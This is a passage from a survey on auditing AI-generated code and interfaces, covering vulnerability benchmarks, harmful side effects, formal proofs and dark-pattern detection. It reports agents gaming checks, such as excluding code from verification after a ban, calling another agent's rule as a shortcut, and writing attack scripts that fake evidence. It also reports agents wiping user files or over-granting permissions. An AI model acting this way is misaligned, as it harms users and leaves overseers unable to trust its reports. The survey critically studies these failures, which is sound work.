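SusVibes and CWEval are useful for comparing models or testing whether a proposed safeguard works. They don't measure how often everyday generated code is vulnerable, because SusVibes includes only features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely, and CWEval includes only tasks where security is critical.

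### When the attack test is wrong

Most new programs have no past fix to supply security tests, so someone, often an AI model, has to write them. AI-written tests can report vulnerabilities that don't exist. Le and colleagues describe attack scripts that replace the function they should be attacking with their own version. Other scripts open a secret file themselves, print its contents and report a leak. In both cases the evidence looks convincing, but the program under test didn't produce it.

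The FALCON system checks each attack script twice to make sure that the evidence comes from the target and not from the script itself. Before running a script, it rejects any that redefines the target or performs the dangerous operation itself. During the run, it records which functions are called, and it accepts only evidence that it can trace to the target. These checks rejected 11.4% of the scripts that models wrote for SusVibes. An auditor who uses generated attacks without such checks should at least read the script behind each finding.

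Generated tests can also contain wrong expectations. A model that writes a complete security test has to choose an attack and decide how a safe program would respond. FALCON separates these jobs. One model writes the attack without stating the expected result, and FALCON then checks the record of what happened against fixed rules. A model judges only the cases that the rules can't settle.

Le and colleagues tested whether this separation matters by having GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds. When the feedback came from complete tests written by the model, the share of programs that were secure under those tests rose by 11.8 percentage points, but the share that both worked and were secure under CWEval's hidden tests fell by 1.7 points. With FALCON's feedback, the two shares rose by 33.3 and 25.2 points. Tests that guided the repairs, like a scanner that helped train a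 generator, are a poor choice for the audit, so it needs new ones.

FALCON helped much less on SusVibes. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's solutions had been working but insecure, yet FALCON raised the share that were both working and secure by only 5 points, to 25.3%. The attacks may have missed most of the vulnerabilities in these large projects, or the agent may have failed to fix the ones they exposed.

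An audit should also record when a test was inconclusive. If FALCON rejects every attack script, or none of them reaches the target, it reports "no evidence" instead of "secure". With only two verdicts, a program that failed to start in the container would get the same result as one that withstood fifty attacks.

A log showing that the generator tested its own code for security is weak evidence that the code is secure. Wang and colleagues examined 166 working SusVibes solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol. When the agent had run any security test, its solution was slightly less likely to pass the benchmark's security tests (a correlation of −0.19). Testing the particular property at stake correlated weakly with passing (0.20). The agent may test more when a task is harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did the labelling, so these correlations don't show that testing does harm. They are a reason to check which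 property a test targets before counting it as evidence that the code is secure.

A specific attack is also more useful than the name of a weakness to whoever repairs the code. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, its share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked. Wang and colleagues likewise found that naming the weakness barely helped their model, while hints with actual attack inputs and the correct response helped more.

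### What to attack after a repair

The right attacks depend on how generated code tends to go wrong. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected examples by giving 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The 1,030 usable results went through four levels of checking:

- The code must be free of syntax errors.
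- It must pass the available functional checks.
- Bandit must report no high-severity problem.
- Its score for "exploitability" must stay below a threshold.

Despite its name, the last level scores code by matching patterns in it, not by attacking it. The score goes up if, for example, a patch contains both user input and a dangerous operation. Code that passed the first two levels but failed either of the other two became a candidate for what the paper calls a *silent failure*. One researcher read all 252 candidates and confirmed 170. A second independently judged 35 cases, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.71).

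The paper classes 82 of the 170 cases as *omission*, meaning the agent left out a protection the task called for. In about half of these, the agent kept a dangerous operation from the original code, sometimes renaming variables or adding a length check around it. Repeating the original attack should expose most such failures.

Another 36 were cases of *inadequacy*, in which the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing file paths as plain text, without accounting for how a computer interprets them. One attack may well fail against such a defence while a variation succeeds, so an auditor should try several known ways around a defence before accepting it.

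The remaining 52 were cases of *introduction*, in which the agent's own changes created a new vulnerability. Most were in configuration, such as settings files that the agents generated along with the code. A test for the original flaw can still pass because the new one is somewhere else, so the auditor has to examine everything the agent delivered, including files that nobody requested.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the results, but this is not a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find patterns that were rare in earlier ones. Nobody read the code that had passed both Bandit and the pattern score either, so permission faults, which leave no telltale pattern, could easily be under-represented. A current model might also produce a different mix, perhaps with fewer obvious omissions, so the percentages should go out of date sooner than the three categories.

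### Harm without an attacker

An agent's code can also complete a harmless task while causing harm that the user did not intend, which *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls *harmful success*. The benchmark pairs each task test with a harm test that checks the files and settings left behind for one particular kind of damage.

The benchmark starts from 200 tasks that ask for a shell script, a short program of operating-system commands, and that already had correctness tests. An agent first solves the original task. A second model, the proposer, then studies what the agent did, makes a small change to the request, and writes a harm test for something that might go wrong. The change either leaves a detail vague or gives the agent more freedom, but it must not ask for the harm.

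The agent attempts the new version without seeing either test. If it completes the task and causes the harm, the researchers keep that version. If not, the proposer uses the record of the failed attempt to revise the version, up to five versions in total. The task test stays the same, which keeps the proposer from drifting to a different task. This search produced 1,046 candidates from four agents and two proposers. Two AI models scored the candidates for quality, and the top 150 became VeriHarm-Bench.

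One of the original tasks is to write a script that adds the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt`, renumbers the lines and can be run more than once. The new version also requires that the script not add the same content again. An agent met this requirement by emptying `file2.txt` after the merge, which leaves nothing to add the next time. The task test passes because `file1.txt` is correct. The harm test checks `file2.txt` and detects that the script wiped the user's source file.

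In other items, the agent grants too much access. In one, the user wants to avoid access problems for teammates, and the agent lets everyone on the system change the files. In another, the agent sets up a web server that accepts connections from any network when it should accept them only from the same machine.

Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger models that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without the harm. The other completions, 58.2% of all tasks, were harmful successes (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

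| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score for completing tasks but the worst for completing them safely, so choosing a model by task score would have meant picking the one that most often caused damage.

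The 58.2% rate comes only from tasks on which an agent had already caused harm, so it should not be read as the chance that an ordinary request ends in harm. Suppose an agent does damage on 20 of 10,000 everyday requests, and a researcher gives only those 20 to a second agent that behaves similarly. The second agent might do damage on 12 of them, a rate of 60%, even though the rate for everyday requests could be close to 0.2%.

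The proposers also searched for wording that would cause harm. Their first rewording produced a harmful success in only 16% or 21% of searches, depending on the proposer, and the other candidates took more attempts. The 58.2% does show that wording that leads weaker models to cause harm often does the same to stronger ones. To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to run harm tests on a random sample of real requests.

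Some of the harm tests are also debatable. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 items and by majority vote judged 21 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. With a sample this small, the valid share of the full benchmark could be from about 65% to 94%. The reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), which is unsurprising when validity depends on what a user would have expected. For example, some users might not mind losing `file2.txt` once its contents were in the other file.

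The 37.0% for safe success, on the other hand, may be too high. Each item tests for only one named harm, so a script that preserves `file2.txt` but lets every user on the system alter `file1.txt` would count as safe. The tests also examine only the final state, so they miss an agent that loosens a permission and later restores it. SusVibes has a similar limitation. Its tasks average 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests, all written with a known vulnerability in mind.

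Comparing the whole environment before and after the run can catch harms that nobody named in advance. Chen and colleagues mention SABER, a benchmark that detects violations from changes to the agent's workspace. An auditor can similarly list every file that the program created, altered or deleted, along with any changed permissions. That list would include the empty `file2.txt` even if no one had thought to test for it.

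Someone would still have to decide which changes the task justified, since a merge script is supposed to alter `file1.txt`. The comparison also covers only what happened in that run. For example, a test in which one person books one seat will not reveal that a booking program sells the last seat twice under heavy load.

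## Proving that generated code has a property

With formal methods, an auditor describes all or part of a program in logic and can then reason about every possible input at once instead of trying inputs one by one. A *solver*, which looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, can search for an input that violates a condition. A *machine-checked proof*, in which software checks each step, can establish that no such input exists.

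### Searching for an input that breaks a condition

Suppose a generated function in the language C has to store *n* whole numbers. It first requests the memory:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes, so the function requests 4*n* bytes. If the program does this multiplication in 32 bits, it can only represent results up to 2^32 − 1. Above that, the result starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. With *n* = 2^30 + 1, or 1,073,741,825, this happens:

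$$4\times(2^{30}+1) = 2^{32}+4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The function receives 4 bytes of memory, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there. The extra numbers overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker crash the program or take control of it. A test with ten or even ten thousand numbers would pass.

An auditor can use a solver such as Z3 to find the dangerous value instead of guessing it. The solver checks whether any 32-bit *n* satisfies 4*n* < *n*, with the multiplication also in 32 bits. The inequality can't hold without wrap-around, so any solution is a *witness*, an input that makes the calculation go wrong.

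Proving that the line is safe requires a more exact formula, because 4*n* < *n* misses some overflows. If *n* is 1.5 billion, the request for 6 billion bytes wraps to about 1.7 billion, which is larger than *n* but far too small. The auditor should instead ask the solver whether the true product can exceed 2^32 − 1. If the function first rejects any *n* above 2^30 − 1, the solver will find no solution, which proves that the line is safe for every *n* the function accepts.

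### A solver tested on 3,500 programs

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) analyzes 3,500 artifacts that seven models wrote in response to 500 security-sensitive prompts. Its pipeline, COBALT, uses patterns to find suspicious code and then, for some types of flaw, gives the solver Z3 a formula to solve. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the artifacts. Z3 produced witnesses for 1,055 of the flagged artifacts, a little over half, and the other flags depend on pattern matching alone. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, and they conclude that this kind of verification should be mandatory for critical code.

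They compared COBALT with six other tools on a smaller set of 250 artifacts, where Z3 had confirmed 90 findings. The six tools, which included CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit, missed 88 of the 90. For the other two, Semgrep flagged a risky text function in the same code but missed the overflow. Scanners that match patterns or trace data usually don't do the arithmetic needed to find an overflow.

The 90 findings used in the comparison came from COBALT, so COBALT could not miss any of them. If one was a false alarm, the other tools lost a point for correctly not flagging it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure recall against an independent ground truth.

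A witness always satisfies its formula, but the formula may not match the program. In the overflow check Blain and Noiseux describe, *n* can take any 32-bit value, so the formula has a solution wherever the line above appears, regardless of the surrounding code. Z3 adds little here, because the result depends on whether the pattern matcher correctly found that no safeguard exists.

On most current computers, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so the multiplication is also done in 64 bits. With the witness value, the program then requests about 4.3 gigabytes, which may fail, but the multiplication does not wrap. The overflow can still happen if *n* is a 64-bit number, but the smallest dangerous values are then around 2^62.

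The rest of the program may also limit *n*. If every caller restricts it to 1,000, no user can trigger the overflow unless a later change removes that limit.

Another 22 of the 90 findings are in Python, whose ordinary integers grow as needed instead of overflowing. Overflow in memory requests, Blain and Noiseux's explanation for the scanners' misses, therefore can't account for these cases.

The researchers reproduced six of seven findings by running the code, including all four that involved memory. This shows that some of the flaws are real. But they chose which findings to test and supplied the harmful inputs directly, so the result doesn't show how many of the 1,055 an attacker could reach.

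Blain and Noiseux also asked each model to review its own solver-confirmed code. The models recognised 70 of 89 artifacts (79%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. They conclude that models can recognise these weaknesses but often fail to avoid them when writing code. However, every artifact was supposed to be flawed, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The 19 misses may reflect flaws that a model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing code, but no second model reviewed the same code for comparison.

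### Proofs for 123 libraries

Solvers struggle with long programs, especially if a loop can run any number of times. For these programs, an engineer or AI model can write a proof in a *proof assistant*. The proof might identify a fact that holds before the first pass through a loop and show that each pass preserves it. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

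Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for failures. A fuzz test already specifies which functions to call and what counts as failure, so the team could turn it into a property to prove.

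EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs each exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library before proving it safe, the proof applies only to the patched version, and anyone using the old version still has the bug.

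A proof is far better evidence than testing for the property it covers, because it rules out failure on every input within its bounds. The proofs also apply to compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs.

The guarantee depends on a model of the computer. The team assumed a fixed memory budget, a single thread and a RISC-V processor, and assumed that Linux behaves as modelled. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, and the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to an x86 version of the library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete x86 program under Linux, but notes that x86 is considerably harder to model.

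### What a proof leaves out

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, in the proof language Lean and proved important parts of it correct. One theorem shows that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone does not rule out a program that leaves the data unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file.

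In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the application code, but it crashed the archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it, with a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data. It also found a memory flaw in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that is assumed correct in every Lean proof. The runtime added 24 bytes to a requested size without checking for overflow, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes wrapped round to 23. This is the same kind of mistake as in the C example, but with 64-bit numbers.

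A program can also do serious harm without any error of this kind. The shop's customer-search page leaks its records through a valid database command, without crashing or corrupting memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. To prove that the search page is safe, somebody would first have to write down which records each visitor may see.

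For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". An audit report should also state the code version, the permitted inputs and the assumptions behind the proof.

### When the generator also writes the specification

The statement to be proved is the *specification*. A new program often has no fuzz tests or published standard to supply one, so the generator may write the specification as well as the code and proof. The kernel can check that the proof is valid, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted.

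*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The corrected specification also requires every shared element to appear in the result.

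Such errors are common. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested 527 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for programming-contest problems, all of which compiled. Of these, 191 (36%) failed at least one test case. When the same model judged the specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones and rejected 26 of the other 336. About one in seven of the specifications it approved was therefore faulty.

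A specification can be worse if its writer has seen the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. When the verifier would have accepted the fault, the cause was more often that the faulty code had misled the model than that the specification was simply too weak. Whoever writes the specification should therefore work from the user's request without seeing the code.

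Having a separate agent write the code helps, but it doesn't prevent every shortcut. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent wrote a formal rule for who could join a clinical trial, and another was supposed to write matching code from its own reading of the criteria. In one case, the second agent's code called the first agent's rule and returned the answer. The proof succeeded automatically even though nobody had independently worked out who was eligible, but a check for such shortcuts caught the problem.

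Training models to pass verification can make the problem worse. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that a model might weaken the promised result, restrict the allowed inputs, or assume something it should prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that assumed unproved facts while writing security software. After a human reviewer noticed and the team banned the practice, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. An auditor should search the files for such assumptions and exclusions before relying on a successful proof.

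Restricting the inputs can even make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalise the claim "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, but the model restricted *x* to natural numbers, none of which satisfies 3^*x* = 5. The claim therefore could not be false for any allowed *x*, so the proof checker would accept it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but anyone can check this example by hand.

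One remedy is to test the specification itself. *VerusEval* (2026) checks whether a specification accepts correct outputs, rejects wrong ones and excludes invalid inputs. For instance, given the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3], a good specification for the shared-elements function must reject an empty result. Users can also help by approving or rejecting concrete examples. Lahiri reports a study of 15 professional developers in which this raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

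### Harms that resist specification

Some latent harms are easy to specify once somebody knows the rule. A clinic can state that only staff with permission may amend a patient's record, and an airline can state that no two customers may get the same seat. Proving that the code follows the rule may still be difficult. The seat rule, for example, requires a model of simultaneous bookings, which the single-threaded model for the 123 libraries does not include.

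For other harms, nobody can write a complete rule. Keles argues that user interfaces have no mathematical formula for correctness, because the right design depends on guidelines, taste and what users want. A shop could prove that its checkout page never opens with paid insurance already ticked. But a designer could follow that rule and still steer customers towards insurance with a large, bright "Protect my order" button and a faint grey link for declining.

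The shop could then add a rule that both buttons must be the same size and colour, but the designer could change the wording or make customers decline three times. Each rule forbids one known trick, but whether the page manipulates people depends on what they notice, how they interpret it and what they would have chosen otherwise, none of which is in the code.

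## Detecting dark patterns in generated interfaces

Nobody can write a complete rule for when an interface manipulates people, so auditors look for tricks that designers often use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, sort 68 types of dark pattern into six families. An online shop could contain all six:

| Family | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
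| Sneaking | Hides or delays information that would change the decision | A delivery fee appears only on the last page |
| Obstruction | Makes an action harder than it needs to be | Joining takes one click, but leaving takes a phone call |
| Interface interference | Makes one option easier to notice or choose | Paid insurance is already ticked |
| Forced action | Demands something extra before the user can go on | Customers must open an account to see prices |
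| Social engineering | Exploits biases or the wish to follow others | "Only 2 left" appears while the warehouse is full |
| Nagging | Keeps interrupting with the same request | An invitation to join returns after every refusal |

The families overlap. The insurance box is interface interference because it is ticked by default, but someone could also call it sneaking, since the shop has added something to the bill that the customer didn't choose.

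### Patterns that nobody asked for

Language models put dark patterns into designs without being told to. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 13 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search bar, a newsletter sign-up or a discount offer. The prompts described these parts in neutral terms. A third of the prompts also told the model to keep the company's interests in mind, a third asked for user-centred design, and the rest mentioned neither.

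Of the 312 components, 115 (37%) contained at least one dark pattern. The rate was 40% for prompts that favoured the company, 34% for those that favoured the user and 37% for neutral ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. The rate varied far more by type of component. Dark patterns appeared in 92% of newsletter sign-ups and 88% of discount offers, but rarely or never in search bars and order tracking.

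This was weak evidence that the prompt makes no difference. With 104 components per version of the prompt, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was at least about 19 percentage points. Chen and colleagues later published a larger study at the 2026 CHI conference. They tested 1,080 components from newer models and found dark patterns in 56% of them. Prompts that stressed business goals significantly raised the rate, from 52.5% to 68.3%. Prompts that stressed the user's interests lowered it to 46.7%, but this change was not statistically significant.

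The rise from 37% to 56% doesn't mean that models got worse, because the list of patterns and the evidence also changed. In the larger study, the models had to explain their designs, and the labellers found many of the patterns in these explanations and not in the code alone. For example, a model might justify a brightly coloured button as encouraging a "beneficial action" when the action mainly benefits the shop.

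In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) studied whole pages by asking 20 people to build part of a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT, then improve it twice so that more customers would buy a certain shoe or sign up for a newsletter. Participants had to use neutral language and could not edit the code themselves. All 20 sites contained at least one dark pattern, with a mean of five and a maximum of nine. The patterns included countdown timers and invented customer reviews. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer across all the conversations, and only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about social implications.

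Everyone in that study asked twice for more sales or sign-ups, though nobody asked for dark patterns. The result is therefore stronger evidence about pages revised to increase sales or sign-ups than about first drafts.

Neither study shows that AI models use dark patterns more than human designers do. Krauß and colleagues cite a survey that found dark patterns on at least 11% of 11,000 shopping sites, but it searched the pages' text, so it would have missed purely visual patterns. Both studies used general-purpose language models. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes a similar audit of coding agents, visual interface generators and low-code builders, which may behave differently.

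### Where persuasion ends

These rates depend on what the labellers count as a dark pattern. In the 312-component study, three trained designers labelled each component and the majority decided. They recorded 175 manipulative features in the 115 components. Of these, 41 were pop-ups and similar boxes without a close button, and 24 were sign-up forms that didn't present terms or a privacy policy. Either omission could harm someone on a real site, but the models may have left these elements out because the prompt asked for one component rather than a whole page. The labellers also counted bright "Add to Cart" buttons and a 10% discount for joining, which many shop owners would call ordinary marketing.

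Part of the dispute is about intent. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) reserves the term for deliberate designs and calls a bad design that comes from ignorance an anti-pattern. By that standard, much of what Krauß and colleagues found might not qualify, since their participants didn't set out to trick anyone. But an invented review does the same harm to a customer who believes it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

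The EU's Digital Services Act, which Krauß and colleagues quote, instead defines dark patterns by whether they distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices. Designers can create such patterns unknowingly, for instance by copying another site. A definition based on effects suits latent harms better, because these can be accidental. But it requires more evidence, since someone looking at a picture of a page can only guess how it affects users.

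Persuasive design is easiest to defend when it also helps the user. A banner with a genuine deadline gives people useful information. A prominent button helps them find what they came for, though it may also pressure a customer who is trying to leave. Chen and colleagues found that instructions meant to improve usability, such as making functions highly visible, could lead models to produce garish sales banners.

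Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, use two questions to judge whether a design is a dark pattern. Does it violate a reasonable expectation of clarity and ease? If so, how exactly does it get in the user's way? Some cases are still hard to judge. For example, when someone requests a copy of their personal data, a company may check their identity to keep out impostors or to make them give up.

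Even experts disagree fairly often. Sun and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.52 on their first 20 websites and 0.74 on the next 20, after discussing their differences. In *DeceptiLens*, Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues (2025) recruited 14 researchers who had published on dark patterns and had three of them judge each screenshot. All three agreed on 72% of the screenshots, and the kappa was 0.57.

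In the larger study by Chen and colleagues, agreement was better for the last 216 components, averaging 0.82 on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha). By then the three labellers had worked together on the main study. People can learn to apply a rulebook consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that others would accept the rulebook.

Regulators are mainly concerned with whether a design breaks the law. A 2026 study of their views on automated detection is titled *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*. The experts in Kocyigit and colleagues' study also thought that a detector without legal arguments would be of little use to regulators. An audit report can help by listing false claims and concealed charges separately from matters of colour and tone, on which reasonable reviewers will differ.

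### Detectors that read text or page structure

The simplest detectors analyze only the words on a page. A text classifier takes a snippet such as "Hurry, only 2 left", converts it into numbers that represent its meaning, and outputs a label. Developers train it on snippets that people have labelled. The best text tool in Li and colleagues' comparison uses language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.96.

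Those scores apply to patterns that are visible in the wording. The label "Add insurance for £4.99" reads the same whether or not the box beside it is ticked, and "Create an account" reads the same whether or not the customer can skip that step. Another text tool in the comparison, which prompts a large language model, found every case of forced registration in its test, but about 24 of every 25 alarms it raised for that type were false (a precision of 0.04).

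A detector that reads the page's structure can see the ticked box, because the code for it contains the word `checked`:

```html
<input type="checkbox" name="insurance" checked>
```

A rule that reports every box of this kind is easy to write, but it would also report a harmless "Remember my basket" box. More complex rules load the page in an automated browser and check how prominent an element is or whether it blocks the user's path. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) combines such checks with text analysis and reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88, at 2.4 seconds per page. The detector's false alarms include assertive but legitimate pop-ups and cookie banners. It misses patterns that appear only after several clicks, because its crawler doesn't go that far.

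Hand-written rules need constant upkeep, so some researchers train a model on the code instead. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known violations in web pages and rewards the model for finding them. This provides a complete list of the inserted violations, which is rare in this field. But planted violations may be easier to spot than those that arise when a model designs a page to increase sales.

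### Detectors that look at the picture

Many dark patterns depend on size, colour and position, so *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should examine the screen itself. Its detector is an object recogniser, a network that finds particular kinds of element in an image. UIGuard and AidUI, two tools from 2023, also start by finding the buttons, icons and text in a screenshot, and then apply hand-written rules to them. A rule might flag an advertisement with an unusually small close button.

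UIGuard has an overall precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.82, according to figures that Li and colleagues collected. Its recall is highest for tiny close buttons, at 0.94, and falls to 0.45 for false hierarchy, in which one of two equally valid options stands out more. Judging whether two options are equally valid requires understanding what they mean, which is harder than measuring whether a button is unusually small.

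Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, compared both tools with newer models on the basic question of whether a screenshot contains any dark pattern:

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIGuard | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| AidUI | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Image classifier (ResNet101) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The paper also reports precision, but those figures are hard to compare because they imply that about 16% of the images in GPT-4o's test contained a pattern, against 48% in the image classifier's test. The classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same collection.

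Shi and colleagues made this classifier the first stage of a tool called DPGuard. If the classifier flags a screenshot, GPT-4o identifies the type of dark pattern. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its own prompt over 25 rounds, tested the versions on batches of 100 images and kept the best.

Identifying the type of dark pattern proved much harder than detecting that one was present. On screenshots with patterns, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.50. DPGuard's headline recall of 0.69 and precision of 0.63 are higher because "no pattern" counts as another type, so every harmless screenshot that the tool passes improves the score. That test also covers all 3,377 pattern-free images in the collection, apparently including some used to train the classifier.

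Detection results vary widely by type of dark pattern. For disguised advertisements, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) is 0.85 in apps and 0.81 on websites, partly because Shi and colleagues count advertising banners at the top or bottom of the screen as disguised. For hidden costs, the scores are 0.27 in apps and 0.25 on websites. For preselected options, they are 0.55 and 0.28, although a ticked box is one of the easiest patterns to find in the code.

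DPGuard then flagged 24% of screenshots from popular apps and 47% of screenshots from popular websites. If the classifier made errors at the same rates as in its test, the correction formula for scanner alarms gives true rates of about 14% and 45%, and nearly half of the app flags would be false.

### Language models with a taxonomy

A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, can look for a new type of dark pattern without special training. DeceptiLens, a tool by Kocyigit and colleagues, gives GPT-4o a screenshot and prompts it to check for one type at a time. The tool first retrieves a relevant definition or example from two academic papers on dark patterns and adds it to the prompt. GPT-4o then lists the visible features, compares them with the definition, and gives a verdict with a reference.

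The paper reports an overall precision of 89.1% and a recall of 84.5%, with the experts' majority view as the ground truth. These figures don't fit the rest of its results. It also gives separate scores for screenshots on which the experts agreed and those on which they split, and the overall accuracy is higher than either score, which is impossible because it should be an average of the two.

The separate scores correspond to exact counts for 74 screenshots:

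| Experts' view | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pattern, unanimous | 38 | 0 |
| Dark pattern, two to one | 11 | 2 |
| No dark pattern, unanimous | 6 | 9 |
| No dark pattern, two to one | 7 | 1 |

DeceptiLens flagged 49 of 51 screenshots with dark patterns, a recall of 96%. It also flagged 13 of the 23 that most experts considered clean, a specificity of 43%. At these rates, about five of every six flags would be false in a collection where one screenshot in ten contained the pattern. The false-alarm rate could be lower on ordinary screens, because the researchers deliberately included designs that resemble dark patterns.

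The experts rated the explanations highly for clarity and correctness, but some noticed that the model stretched definitions to fit the screen or assumed a claim was false. A fluent explanation can make a false alarm more convincing, so a human reviewer should look at the screenshot before reading the model's reasons.

### What a screenshot cannot show

Several of the most harmful dark patterns can be detected only over time or in the data behind the page. A screenshot of an account page may show a clear "Cancel membership" link, but not whether it leads to a confirmation or to six more screens and a phone number. An invitation to join is ordinary marketing, but it becomes nagging if it reappears after the customer has refused. Detecting a price that rises late in a purchase requires comparing the first price shown with the last.

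False scarcity is even harder to detect, because "Only 2 left" looks the same whether or not it is true. An expert who reviewed DeceptiLens's verdicts objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful".

An auditor of a generated site has an advantage over an outside investigator because the code is available. If "Only 2 left" is fixed text with no connection to a stock database, it will appear however many items are in stock. A countdown that restarts at ten minutes whenever the page loads isn't tied to a real deadline. Checking the code for these takes a few minutes and gives better evidence than any judgement from a screenshot.

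Detecting obstruction requires a person or program to go through the whole process. Sun and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5 to do this and tested it on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californian law entitles people to request their personal data from these companies. The agent found each site's privacy policy, followed the instructions and filled in the request form without submitting it, recording pages and screenshots along the way. It then labelled each of eight types of dark pattern as present or absent and cited its evidence.

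On 100 sites that people had labelled, the agent had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 74.4%. This is one of the strongest evaluations, because the annotators also worked from a record of the whole process. The figures are probably somewhat too high, though, because the prompt included examples derived partly from the same 100 sites. When the prompt contained only definitions, precision was 61% and recall was 60%.

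The scores also leave out sites where the agent failed to finish, often because the browser crashed or the site blocked automated visitors. The agent completed 87% of the labelled sites and 79% of another 356. If patterns were equally common on the unfinished sites, its recall over all 100 labelled sites would be about 65%.

The agent did well when the evidence was on one page. Its recall was 91% for unnecessary steps and 100% for distracting visual elements. For hidden information, such as a way to submit requests that the relevant page doesn't mention, recall was only 40.5%, which corresponds to 17 of 42 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent often failed to open collapsed sections or to connect details from different pages.

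Recall this low badly distorts estimates of how common a pattern is. The agent reported hidden information on 21% of the additional sites it completed. With the recall and specificity from the labelled sites (about 0.40 and 0.94), the correction formula raises that estimate to 44%.

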